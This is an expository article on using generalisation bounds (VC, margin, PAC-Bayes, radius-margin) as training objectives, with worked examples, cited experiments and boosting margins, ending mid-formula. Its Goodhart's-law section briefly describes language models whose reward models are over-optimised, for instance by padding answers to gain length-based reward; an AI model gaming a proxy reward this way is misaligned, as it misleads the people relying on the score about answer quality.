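# Generalisation bounds as training objectives: when minimising the bound makes the model worse

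## What a generalisation bound says and what changes when it is minimised

A generalisation bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how badly a trained model will do on data it has never seen. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the basic tools around 1970, and researchers have since proved bounds for models ranging from linear classifiers to neural networks. These theorems were first meant to explain why learning from a limited sample works at all. But a computer can often calculate the bound from the model and the training data alone, which suggests also using it as a training objective, by adjusting the model to make the bound as small as possible.

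Researchers have trained models by minimising generalisation bounds in many forms since the 1990s. Sometimes this gave good models, but at other times it gave models with a better bound and a worse error on new data, even though the theorem behind the bound was correct. A few lines of algebra can explain how both can happen.

### Risk, empirical risk and the bound

Suppose we have n training examples, each an input with its correct answer, drawn independently from the same source. A learning algorithm picks a model h from a class of candidates, such as all neural networks with a given layout. A loss function scores each prediction. For classification, the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

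The risk R(h) is the model's expected loss on a new example from the same source. The empirical risk r(h) is its average loss on the n training examples. Risk minus empirical risk is the generalisation gap, and a model that overfits has a large one. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because it depends on a source that is known only through the sample. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the field, gives the form that most bounds take. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

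risk ≤ empirical risk + capacity term + confidence term.

The capacity term measures how rich the class of candidates is. The confidence term grows as δ shrinks, where δ is the chance that the sample is unrepresentative enough to make the bound false. Researchers often set δ to 0.05 and speak of 95% confidence.

A generalisation bound concerns only the average over new data from the same source as the training data. Simeone and Romano (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that it gives no usable measure of uncertainty about any individual input.

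### Why choosing a model has a price

Take first a single model that somebody fixed before seeing any data. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( log(1/δ) / 2n ).

With n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the bound adds about 0.039 to the error rate on the sample, so a model that errs on 10% of the sample has a risk below 14%. The same calculation applies to a finished model evaluated on a held-out test set of 1,000 examples.

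The inequality fails for a model chosen using the same data. *Statistical Learning Theory* gives an extreme example in which inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below one half and +1 above it. A classifier that memorises the training labels and outputs +1 everywhere else has an empirical risk of zero but a risk of one half, the same as guessing.

A milder case is closer to ordinary practice. Suppose a million models each guess at random, independently of one another, so that each has a risk of 50%. On 1,000 examples, the luckiest will have an error of about 42%. Its gap is then nearly 0.08, twice the allowance for a single model. This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which allows each model a 5% chance of exceeding the allowance. Among a million models, that can mean 50,000 exceptions, and a search for low training error selects from them.

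The remedy is to divide the permitted chance of failure among all the candidates. With M models, each gets a chance of δ/M, and the allowance becomes √( log(M/δ) / 2n ). Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, calculates an allowance of 0.062 for 100 models and 1,000 examples. For a million models it is about 0.092, which covers the lucky guesser. The allowance grows slowly with the number of models because it depends on M only through its logarithm.

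A uniform bound holds for every model in the class at once. It therefore holds for the model the algorithm selects, whatever the selection method, including choosing the model with the lowest bound.

*Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) defines a uniform bound as one whose allowance is the same constant for every model in the class and every sample. Minimising such a bound is the same as minimising the training error. The training objective changes only when the allowance varies from model to model, because a model can then achieve a lower bound by having a smaller allowance.

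### Class size, margins and PAC-Bayes

Counting models does not work for an infinite class, such as all straight lines in a plane. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the count by what is now the VC dimension: the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. With d for the VC dimension, *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) gives the bound as

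R(h) − r(h) ≤ 2 √( 2 [ d log(2en/d) + log(2/δ) ] / n )

for every h in the class, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The numbers are sobering. For a VC dimension of only 10 and a sample of 1,000, the allowance at 95% confidence is 0.73. A sample of 100,000 brings it down to about 0.095.

The class-size bound is much looser for large neural networks. Alquier's example is a small network with 100 hidden units that reads greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels. Even if each weight can be only +1 or −1, there are 2 to the power 1,000,100 different networks. With 10,000 training images, the class-size formula gives about 5.9 (Alquier prints 13.58). An error rate cannot exceed 1, so either figure is useless, and researchers call such a bound vacuous. According to *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), the VC dimension of modern networks is typically much larger than the number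 of training examples, which makes their VC bounds vacuous too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives this as the reason for turning to margin and PAC-Bayes bounds, whose terms depend on the particular model and data as well as on the architecture.

A margin is the distance by which a prediction falls on the correct side of the decision. For a linear classifier it is the distance from a training point to the dividing line or plane. The raw score will not do as a measure, because doubling all the weights doubles every score and changes no prediction, so one divides by the size of the weights. *Statistical Learning Theory* states a typical margin bound for linear classifiers as

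R(h) ≤ ν(h) + √( (c/n) [ (D²/ρ²) log²(n) + log(1/δ) ] ).

Here ρ is the required margin, ν(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong or gets right by less than ρ, and D is the radius of a ball that contains the data. Doubling ρ cuts D²/ρ² to a quarter but also raises ν(h). The number of input dimensions does not appear in the bound, which is why margins are so attractive in high-dimensional problems. The theorem guarantees that the constant c exists but does not give its value, so in this form the bound shows the tradeoff between D²/ρ² and ν(h) but cannot be calculated as an actual percentage.

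PAC-Bayes bounds concern a whole distribution over models, from which one draws a model at random for each prediction. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The user fixes one distribution, the prior π, before seeing the data, and may choose another, the posterior ρ, afterwards. Alquier's basic version, for a loss between 0 and 1 and any number λ > 0 fixed in advance, is

average risk ≤ average empirical risk + λ/8n + [ KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) ] / λ,

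where both averages run over models drawn from ρ. The KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It does the job that log M did before. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over M models and the posterior puts everything on one of them, the divergence is exactly log M, and with the best λ the formula turns back into the allowance for a choice among M. For a neural network the usual prior is a bell curve around some starting weights. If the posterior is a bell curve of the same width around the trained weights, the divergence is the squared distance between the two centres divided by twice the variance. So the penalty falls on how far training has carried the weights.

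This bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so one can choose the posterior that minimises it. Alquier shows that this posterior gives each model its prior weight times e to the power −λ r(h), rescaled so that the weights add up to one. If training error has already selected the model, a poor λ loosens the bound but does not change the model. When the bound is the training objective, λ also affects the predictor itself. Alquier warns that if the bound is not tight, the λ that minimises it will probably not perform well in practice.

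### The slack inequality

That warning has a general form. Write B(h) for the value of a bound at model h, and call the amount by which it exceeds the true risk its slack:

B(h) = R(h) + s(h), with s(h) ≥ 0 whenever the bound holds.

Let g be the model that minimises the bound and h* the model with the lowest risk. Because g minimises B, we have B(g) ≤ B(h*), which is to say R(g) + s(g) ≤ R(h*) + s(h*). Rearranging gives

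R(g) − R(h*) ≤ s(h*) − s(g).

The left side is the increase in risk from training on the bound instead of on the risk itself, which we cannot observe. The right side is how much more slack the bound has for the best model than for the chosen one. Two models are enough to show what can go wrong.

| | Risk | Slack | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

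Minimising the bound selects model B. The bound guarantees a risk of at most 0.22, which is true, since model B's risk is 0.10. But model B makes more than three times as many mistakes as the rejected model. Under the inequality, selecting by the bound could have increased the risk by up to 0.28, and the actual increase was 0.07.

The problem is the difference in slack between the models, not the amount of slack. If both had a slack of 0.40, their bounds would be 0.43 and 0.50, and minimising the bound would correctly pick model A. Even a vacuous bound can rank models correctly if its slack is the same for all of them. If a sharper proof that works only for simple models like B then cut B's slack to 0.12, the best available certificate would improve from 0.43 to 0.22, but minimising the bound would now pick B, the worse model. Proving a tighter bound therefore does not guarantee that minimising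 it will produce a better model.

When a bound consists of the empirical risk plus an allowance, its slack is the allowance minus the true generalisation gap. Slack is therefore large when the allowance is much larger than the overfitting that occurs. Large neural networks that do well on new data are the obvious candidates. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) constructs settings in which, for any chosen margin, the trained classifier's test error is small but the uniform bound is nearly vacuous, so almost the entire bound is slack.

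Arlot and Massart (2008), in *Data-driven Calibration of Penalties for Least-Squares Regression*, derive the same inequality for choosing among regression models of different complexity. They add a penalty to each model's training error and compare that penalty with an "ideal penalty", the true generalisation gap. The difference between the two penalties corresponds to the slack. If the penalty equalled the ideal one for every model, minimising the penalised training error would find the best model.

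The inequality also limits the loss to at most s(h*), the slack of the best model, because s(g) cannot be negative. For a model fixed before the data are seen, that slack is at most the model's own allowance plus a Hoeffding term. In the lecture notes *Nonuniform Learning*, Sutherland (2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for structural risk minimisation, the classical method of choosing model size by minimising a bound. In the earlier example of a million models and 1,000 examples, the chosen model's risk exceeds the best one's by at most 0.092 + 0.039, or about 0.13, with 90% confidence. This guarantee is weak if the best risk is 0.03.

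Sutherland then lists reasons to distrust the method in practice. The inequalities behind a bound have to hold for nearly any source of data, so they are conservative for the source at hand. A standard step in the proofs introduces a factor of 2 that is essentially unnecessary, at least for one kind of regression with Gaussian data. If some model in the class fits the problem perfectly, error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, but an algorithm built on the general bound still uses a rate of 1/√n. All of this inflates the penalty for complexity and favours models that are too simple, so the quality of the trained model depends on how tight the proof is. Sutherland advises trying several classes and algorithms and choosing the best on validation data.

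### From a full bound to a regulariser

Most people who say that a bound motivated their training method minimised the training loss plus a regulariser, a term that favours some models over others. They took the idea for the regulariser from the bound but did not minimise the bound itself, and the two procedures have different guarantees.

Sutherland follows the route from one to the other for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. The full bound charges for the length of the weight vector, multiplied by the maximum size of an input and by some slowly varying logarithms that involve δ. The simplification begins by treating the logarithms as constant over the range that matters. It then gathers all the constants into one number λ, to be set by tuning. What remains is

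training loss + (λ/√n) × length of the weight vector.

Practitioners usually square the length, which gives the same set of solutions as λ varies. The result is ordinary regularised logistic regression, which is very successful, but the value of its objective is no longer a generalisation bound.

The original theorem is uniform, so it applies to the trained weights no matter which objective produced them, and one can still get a certificate by evaluating it after training. But there is no longer a limit on how much worse minimising the objective can make the model. The slack inequality holds for any objective if slack is defined as the objective minus the risk. This slack is never negative for a true bound, but it can be negative for a regulariser with a freely chosen λ. Minimisation can then select a model that overfits far more than the objective accounts for.

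Arlot and Massart analyse this asymmetry. A penalty that is too large still leaves a guarantee, though possibly a poor one, while a penalty that is too small can leave none. They show that below a certain minimal penalty, the procedure picks one of the most complex models available and the risk becomes very large. Their paper also describes a case where, unlike in Sutherland's example, a factor of 2 is needed. In penalties based on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels, the theory required the factor but some practitioners left it out. Arlot later proved it necessary in general. Whether a constant can be dropped therefore depends on the problem and can't be determined from the formula alone.

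With PAC-Bayes bounds, the two procedures look almost identical when written out. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019) trains neural networks on objectives taken directly from the theorems. It contrasts them with an earlier method by Blundell and colleagues that used the same terms but added a tunable factor to the KL term, which it calls the "KL killing trick". The reason to accept the unaltered bound is that it might make a held-out test set unnecessary. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) calls this aim self-certified learning, in which all the available data are used both to train a predictor and to certify its risk with a tight bound. A reweighted objective doesn't provide that certificate unless the full bound is computed afterwards.

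Objectives that add a weighted KL term to a training loss are also used outside learning theory. Simeone and Romano note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of fitting language models to people's preferences, has an objective of this form. The language model corresponds to the posterior, the pre-trained model to the prior, and the negative of a learned reward to the training loss. Here practitioners tune the weight on the KL term, and a low value of the objective gives no guarantee about what people would think of the answers.

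When a method "based on a bound" does badly, the possible causes depend on whether its designers minimised the full bound or a regulariser derived from it. If they minimised a full uniform bound that holds, the only possible cause is uneven slack, meaning that the gap between the bound and the true risk differs between models. If they minimised a regulariser, changes made between the theorem and the code may also have broken its connection with the risk.

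### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He observed that patterns in economic data tend to break down when the authorities start using them to steer the economy. Later writers shortened this to the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) points out that overfitting can be regarded as an instance of Goodhart's law, because training error is a fair measure of a model until an algorithm minimises it. A generalisation bound is meant to correct this by adding enough to the training error that the sum remains an upper bound on the error on new data, even after optimisation. But the bound can hold for every model and still rank the models wrongly. That paper and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025)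 are part of a mathematical literature on how severe such effects can become.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relation to the goal. When a bound is minimised, the goal is low risk and the proxy is a low value of B.

The regressional variant is the simplest, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. If a proxy equals the goal plus noise, choosing the highest proxy value selects for high noise as well as a good result. For a bound, the noise is slack, so a search for low B finds models with low slack as well as models with low risk. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the chosen option is still better than average, but not as good as its proxy value suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about,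 calls this the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for the expected noise. Slack is harder to correct for than random noise because it tends to be systematically larger for complex models, and measuring it would require knowing the true risk, which cannot be observed.

In the extremal variant, optimisation leaves the region where the relation between proxy and goal was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Among networks that ordinary training produces, those with smaller weights may well do better on new data. But if the weights are all zero, the model gives the same output for every input, so its generalisation gap is negligible and its predictions are worthless. A full bound gives some protection because it includes the empirical risk, which rises as the fit gets worse, but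 a regulariser with a large enough λ will still drive the weights close to zero.

The causal variant arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length in a language model. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not improve it. Similarly, networks trained on clean data might have both large margins and low risk, but forcing the margins up does not clean the data. The crudest form is to alter the measurement directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. Doubling a linear classifier's weights to double its raw margin does the same thing, which is why margins are divided by the size of the weights.

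Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. A training algorithm has no goals, but a company that has to show its customers a low certified error rate does. It might compute twenty different bounds, each valid with 95% confidence, and publish the lowest. Each theorem would be correct, but the twenty 5% chances of failure can add up to 100%, so the published figure would have no guaranteed confidence. To fix this, the company would have to divide the 5% among the twenty bounds before looking at the results, as it would when choosing among models, and accept a slightly higher figure.

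## Choosing model size and kernels by minimising a bound

Anyone fitting a model must choose its complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree, the number of hidden units in a network or the degree of a polynomial. Training error is not enough to make this choice, because it keeps falling as the model grows. In a 1982 book, Vapnik proposed adding the complexity penalty from a generalisation bound to the training error and choosing the size with the lowest total. Researchers later used a bound in a similar way to choose the kernel of a support vector machine, a classifier that seeks a wide margin between classes.

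### Structural risk minimisation

In structural risk minimisation, the user must arrange the candidates in nested classes before anyone looks at the data. Each class contains the one before, as with decision trees of depth at most 1, 2, 3 and so on. The user then divides the permitted chance of failure δ among the classes. Sutherland gives class k a share of 6/(π²k²), so the first class gets about 61% of δ, the tenth gets about 0.6%, and the shares of infinitely many classes add up to one. Each class has its own uniform bound, with an allowance that grows with the size of the class.

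The algorithm goes through the classes in order. In each class, it finds the model with the lowest training error and adds the allowance for that class to the error. It keeps the model with the lowest total so far, and stops once the allowance for every remaining class alone exceeds that total.

In theory, choosing the class by minimising the bound is almost as good as knowing the right class from the start. If the best model lies in class k, the guarantee worsens by roughly √(log k / n), which is about 0.02 for the hundredth class and 10,000 examples. Because the allowance for any fixed class shrinks to zero as the sample grows, the risk of the chosen model approaches the lowest risk in any of the classes. With a small sample, however, the allowance for the right class may be so large that minimising the bound selects a much simpler model.

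### An experiment with intervals

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, tested how much this matters on a simple problem. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true rule cuts this interval into 100 equal segments with alternating labels, and noise flips each training label with a fixed probability. Class d contains every rule with at most d switches of label, and d also serves as its VC dimension. For this problem, unlike most, a fast algorithm finds the model with the lowest training error in each class, and one can calculate that model's true risk exactly.

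They compared three ways of choosing d. Guaranteed Risk Minimisation, Vapnik's bound-based rule, minimises

training error + (d/n) × ( 1 + √( 1 + n × training error / d ) ).

Vapnik's own formula has d × ( ln(2n/d) + 1 ) in place of each d in the penalty. Kearns and colleagues left the logarithm out because it made the rule uncompetitive, so the version they tested was no longer a bound. For example, with 1,000 examples, 20% noise and the logarithm included, a correct model with a training error of 20% has a total of about 1.09. A model that gives the same answer everywhere has a training error of about 50% and no penalty, so its total is about 0.50. The correct model needs roughly 5,000 examples to beat that constant model with the logarithm, but only about 900 without it.

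The second method, minimum description length, comes from information theory. It picks the model that gives the shortest description of the training labels, counting the bits needed to encode where the switches are and to list the model's mistakes. The third is hold-out validation (the paper calls it cross-validation), which trains on 90% of the examples and picks the model with the fewest errors on the other 10%.

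None of the three methods had the lowest risk at every sample size. With 20% noise, the bound-based rule chose models that were too small until it had about 1,500 examples. In one run with 500 examples, it chose about 40 switches. Description length chose too many, about 200, which was enough to reproduce every noisy label, but it still had the lower risk. Below about 1,000 examples, description length had the lowest risk of the three, sometimes by a wide margin. Between about 1,000 and 2,500, the bound-based rule was best because it had nearly or fully reached the correct size while description length was still fitting noise. Above that, all three performed about equally well.

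Without noise, all three methods soon settled on the right model size as the sample grew. With more noise, the bound-based rule needed only slightly more data before it stopped choosing models that were too small. Noise harmed description length much more, and at 40% noise it still selected models that memorised labels with 15,000 examples. At 20% noise, hold-out validation was not the best method at any sample size, but it stayed close to the best and clearly beat each of the other two where that one was weak.

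Kearns and colleagues tried halving the bound-based penalty, which was too large. This lowered the risk at small sample sizes, but as the sample grew, the rule chose oversized models before returning to 100 switches, and it needed more examples to get there than description length had. Replacing the VC dimension with a smaller "effective" dimension had similar results. When they instead raised the description-length penalty by a quarter, that method chose no switches until it had nearly 2,000 examples.

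### Why no penalty suits every problem

The paper then proves that this difficulty affects all penalty-based rules, which pick d by minimising some function of the training error and d/n that increases in both. Structural risk minimisation with VC bounds is essentially such a rule. For any sample size, there are two problems such that every penalty-based rule has a risk on at least one of them that exceeds the best available by a constant.

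In the first problem, the training labels are noisy but the true answer is the same for every input, so the best model has no switches. Each added switch helps the model fit the noise, so the training error falls steadily while the risk rises.

In the second example, the inputs are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether the first n/2 bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. A model that uses fewer than n/2 bits does no better than guessing. Training error therefore stays flat as the models grow, then drops to zero at n/2 bits, where the risk is also zero.

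If a rule selects the large model in the second problem, it uses a complexity of n/2 to remove the training error. A model of the same complexity can remove the training error in the first problem by fitting all the noisy labels. Because the rule depends only on training error and complexity, it cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must fit much of the noise in the first problem. If the rule instead rejects the large model, it fails on the second problem. With 40% noise in the first problem, one can arrange the construction so that the rule loses at least 12 percentage points of accuracy on one problem or the other.

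Hold-out validation succeeds on both, because it measures each model's error on fresh examples. A second theorem in the paper limits how far it can fall behind any rival method on any problem. With a tenth of the data held out, it does about as well as any rival would with 90% of the examples, apart from a term for the error in the hold-out test. It therefore falls far behind a rival that uses all the data only when the missing tenth would have greatly improved training.

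Kearns and colleagues concede that the two problems must be tuned to the sample size and that the bit-counting problem is unlike most learning in practice. But the theorem implies that no allowance based only on model size and training error can have even slack on all problems.

### The radius-margin bound

A support vector machine separates two classes with the plane that has the largest margin, usually after transforming the inputs into a feature space. The user specifies the transformation through a kernel, a function that gives the inner product of any two transformed inputs without calculating the transformed inputs themselves. Choosing a kernel is again a choice among model classes, and the training error is little help because many kernels allow a perfect fit.

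Chapelle, Vapnik and colleagues (2002), in *Choosing Multiple Parameters for Support Vector Machines*, use a bound that depends on the margin ρ and on the radius D of the smallest ball that contains the transformed training points. If the data are separable, then

expected risk ≤ (1/n) × average of D²/ρ².

The bound comes from leave-one-out testing, in which one removes a training example, retrains on the rest, tests the result on the missing example, and repeats this for all n examples. The share of errors is an almost unbiased estimate of the risk, but it takes n rounds of training. D²/ρ² limits the number of errors and needs only one round. (For a plane that need not pass through the origin, the proof gives four times this value, which doesn't affect where the minimum lies.)

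This is weaker than a uniform bound because it concerns an average over many samples and assumes a kernel fixed in advance. A value of D²/ρ² computed from one sample is therefore only an estimate, and the theorem does not cover a kernel chosen to make that value small. Chapelle and colleagues left a bound for the whole procedure to future work.

### Raising the margin by changing the units

Dividing by the size of the weights does not protect the margin against a change in the scale of the features. Multiply every feature by c. The plane that separated the old points, moved outwards by the same factor, separates the new ones in exactly the same way, so every prediction stays the same. But all distances are now c times as large, including the margin and the radius:

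(cD)² / (cρ)² = D²/ρ².

Suppose a classifier separates 1,000 points with a margin of 0.5, and the points lie in a ball of radius 5. The squared ratio of radius to margin is 100, and the bound is 10%. Recording the features in units a tenth as large gives a margin of 5 and a radius of 50, so the bound is still 10%. Someone who updated the margin but kept the old radius would calculate a bound of 0.1%, even though the classifier hadn't changed.

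Multiple kernel learning builds a kernel as a weighted sum of given kernels and fits the weights together with the classifier. Most early methods chose both to make the margin large. Gai, Chen and Zhang (2010), in *Learning Kernels with Radiuses of Minimum Enclosing Balls*, pointed out that the margin does not measure how good a kernel is, because it is not adjusted for the kernel's scale. Multiplying even a bad kernel by a large enough number can make its margin as large as one likes, so an optimiser can increase the margin without improving the kernel.

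With real data the effect is worse than a meaningless number. Most support vector machines have a soft margin, which tolerates some points on the wrong side of the margin. They minimise

½ × (length of the weight vector)² + C × (total violation of the margin),

where the user sets C. Multiplying the kernel by a stretches the features by √a, so weights shorter by the same factor give the same scores. The first term shrinks by a factor of a and the second stays the same. That is equivalent to leaving the kernel alone and multiplying C by a. An optimiser that can enlarge the kernel freely will therefore remove the preference for a large margin and leave only the pressure to fit the training data.

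The usual remedy is to fix the sum of the kernel weights, or the sum of their squares. This stops the scale from growing for weighted sums of kernels, but the learned mixture still depends on the initial scale of each kernel, because a kernel with larger values provides more margin for the same weight. Giving all the kernels the same trace (the sum of the squared lengths of the training points in feature space) beforehand reduces this dependence. For kernels that depend on their parameters in a more complicated way, limiting the parameters may not even keep the scale finite.

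Gai and colleagues restored the radius to the objective by multiplying the squared length of the weight vector by D², which gives a term corresponding to D²/ρ². Multiplying the kernel by any positive number then leaves the objective unchanged. When the kernel is a weighted sum of other kernels, the initial scales of those kernels and the type of constraint no longer affect the solution.

Gai, Chen and Zhang, in *Learning Kernels via Margin-and-Radius Ratios*, compare the methods on eleven data sets with twenty kernels each, all scaled to the same trace. With kernel weights that add up to one, their method beat learning by the margin alone on nine data sets and tied on the other two. Accuracy rose from 79.5% to 86.5% on one set of DNA sequences and from 85.5% to 93.3% on a set of molecules. The method achieved these gains even though the usual remedy, a common trace and a fixed sum of weights,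 already kept the scale from growing without limit. Still, with the same constraint, learning by the margin alone did worse than an equal mixture of all twenty kernels on only one data set.

A single point far from the others can determine the radius of the smallest enclosing ball. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2013) warn in *An Efficient Approach to Integrating Radius Information into Multiple Kernel Learning* that this sensitivity to outliers may harm the learned kernel.

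### Tuning by the radius-margin bound

Chapelle and colleagues had used the ratio to tune kernels years earlier. They first tuned two numbers, C and the width of a Gaussian kernel, which controls how quickly the similarity between two points fades with distance. On five standard data sets, minimising D²/ρ² gave test errors within a percentage point of those from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. The bound gave slightly lower errors on three of the five. Cross-validation took 500 rounds of training to choose the two numbers, whereas minimising the bound took between 3 and 14 on average, because it used the gradient instead of trying every combination.

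The gradient also let the procedure tune far more parameters than a search could handle. Giving each of 16 image regions its own scale reduced the error from 9.9% to about 9% in separating the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. When each of the 256 pixels had its own scale, the procedure gave small scales to pixels near the border, which carry little information. In a study of 60 patients with a type of brain tumour, choosing 60 of 7,129 genes in this way reduced the errors in predicting treatment outcomes from 24 to 15.

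Geoffrey Hinton taught students that picking the model with the lowest VC bound is sensible only if one thinks the bound is fairly tight, which it usually isn't. The radius-margin bound isn't tight either, and Chapelle and colleagues describe it as too rough to estimate the test error. A much more accurate estimate that they also tried gave only slightly better classifiers. They concluded that a bound used to choose parameters must have its minimum in the right place, but that the bound's height hardly matters.

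But the results depended on the form of the soft margin. The L2 form penalises the square of each violation. It is mathematically the same as a machine that allows no violations but has a slightly altered kernel, so the theorem still applies. The L1 form penalises the violations themselves, and the theorem does not apply to it. Duan, Keerthi and Poo (2003), in *Evaluation of simple performance measures for tuning SVM hyperparameters*, found that the radius-margin bound predicted the best settings very well for L2. For L1, none of the quick-to-compute measures they tested was as reliable as cross-validation.

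*Radius Margin Bounds for Support Vector Machines with the RBF Kernel* (Chung, Kao and colleagues, 2002) gives figures for the L1 version that Duan, Keerthi and Poo used. The table shows test errors in per cent when only the kernel width varies.

| Data set | L1, best width | L1, width from the bound | L2, best width | L2, width from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 10.4 | 55.9 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
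| Image | 1.9 | 25.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Splice | 9.5 | 15.5 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Waveform | 10.2 | 15.3 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Tree | 10.9 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 17.0 |

On the banana and image data, the L1 version of the bound was lowest at the largest width in the search range, where the kernel treats nearly all points as alike. Minimising the L2 version avoided this and gave a width close to the best one on every data set except the last.

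Chung and colleagues also derived two tighter versions of the L2 bound, and both selected worse classifiers. When they tuned C with the width fixed, the error on the splice data was about 10% with the original bound, 12.5% with the first tighter version and 48% with the second. The original bound overestimates the error most when C is very small, which keeps the minimum out of a region where the classifier hardly fits the data. The tighter versions removed part of that overestimate, so the minimum moved towards that region. The slack inequality allows a tighter bound to select a worse model, and this happened here with real data. Because of this, Chung and colleagues designed a new L1 objective with an extra penalty at small C, and it was competitive with L2 when they tuned both parameters together.

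On a larger problem with 49,990 training examples, tuning by the bounds gave errors of 2.9% for L1 and 2.2% for L2, against 1.4% with cross-validation, but took much less computing time. Gai and colleagues had worse results when they used Chapelle and colleagues' method to learn mixtures of kernels. On one medical data set, it reached 52% accuracy, against 76.5% for an equal mixture. They attribute such failures to a remaining sensitivity to scale. Although the method is based on a scale-free ratio, rescaling the kernel with C fixed produces a different classifier, which changes the ratio.

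Later comparisons favoured cross-validation. *Empirical comparison of cross-validation and internal metrics for tuning SVM hyperparameters* tested five measures computed from the training set, including the radius-margin bound, and found that five-fold cross-validation chose parameters with better accuracy on new data. Wainer and Cawley (2017) report in *Empirical Evaluation of Resampling Procedures for Optimising SVM Hyperparameters* that practitioners by then usually tuned support vector machines by cross-validation or similar resampling. The gradient method remained useful for tuning many parameters, but with a different objective. In *An Efficient Method for Gradient-Based Adaptation of Hyperparameters in SVM Models*, Keerthi, Sindhwani and Chapelle applied it to a smoothed version of the validation error instead of the bound.

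## Boosting algorithms that maximise the margin

Boosting combines many weak classifiers into a strong one by a weighted vote. It was not designed to produce large margins, as support vector machines are, but in the late 1990s researchers noticed that it produced them anyway. They proved a generalisation bound based on the margins that seemed to explain why boosting overfitted so little. Others then designed boosting algorithms to make the margins larger still, but these often had higher test errors than the original.

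### AdaBoost

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published AdaBoost, probably the best-known boosting algorithm, in 1997. It starts by giving every training example the same weight, with the weights adding up to one, and then repeats four steps for a chosen number of rounds:

1. Train a base classifier, such as a small decision tree, on the weighted examples.
2. Calculate its edge γ, the total weight of the examples it gets right minus the total weight of those it gets wrong.
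3. Give it a vote of α = ½ ln( (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) ).
4. Raise the weights of the examples it got wrong and lower the others, so that the next classifier concentrates on the mistakes.

For example, a tree that is right on 70% of the weight has an edge of 0.4 and gets a vote of 0.42. The examples it got wrong then go from 30% of the total weight to 50%.

In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues ran AdaBoost on a letter-recognition data set where a single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, the trees' combined vote had a training error of zero and a test error of 8.4%. By round 1,000 the test error had fallen to 3.1%, although the combined trees then had more than two million nodes.

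Freund and Schapire's early bound could not explain this. It adds to the training error a term that grows with √(Td/n), where T is the number of rounds, d is the VC dimension of the base classifiers and n is the number of training examples. This term is about 14 times as large for 1,000 trees as for five, and the training error is zero in both cases, so minimising the bound would mean stopping after five.

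### The voting margin and its bound

Training error measures only whether the vote was right, while the voting margin also measures how clear the result was. With two classes, the margin is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the share for the wrong one. It runs from −1, when every tree is wrong, to 1, when every tree is right. Using shares instead of raw votes makes the margin independent of scale.

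On the letter data, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5 after five rounds. After 100 rounds none did, so AdaBoost kept changing the vote in a way that training error does not measure.

Schapire and colleagues proved a bound that depends on these margins. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weighted vote f and every threshold θ > 0 satisfy

R(f) ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + O( √( [ ln n · ln|H| / θ² + ln(1/δ) ] / n ) ).

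Here |H| is the number of base classifiers, and O stands for a constant factor. The bound does not depend on the number of boosting rounds. If there are infinitely many base classifiers, a similar bound uses their VC dimension instead of |H|.

The proof approximates the full vote with a small committee of N trees, each drawn at random with probability equal to its share of the vote and given one vote. If the full vote has a margin of at least θ on an example, the committee will almost certainly agree with it once N is a few times ln n/θ². There are at most |H|^N such committees, so the penalty for choosing among them depends on N ln|H|, just as the penalty for choosing among M models depends on ln M. A vote of 1,000 trees with large margins is therefore almost as simple as a vote of far fewer trees.

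Schapire and colleagues offered the bound as a qualitative explanation and said that it was too loose for practical predictions. With a million base classifiers, a threshold of 0.5 and 99% confidence, the explicit version gives an allowance of about 0.93 for 1,000 examples, 0.35 for 10,000 and 0.12 for 100,000.

They also proved that AdaBoost tends to increase margins. In each round it gives the most weight to the examples with the lowest margins so far. If every tree keeps an edge above some fixed value, the share of training examples with margins below half that value shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

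### Maximising the smallest margin

If θ is just below the smallest margin on the training set, the first term of the bound is zero and only the allowance remains. Raising the smallest margin then lowers the bound. Leo Breiman, a statistician, proved a sharper bound for this case in a 1999 paper. It is proportional to

ln n · ln|H| / (n θ₀²),

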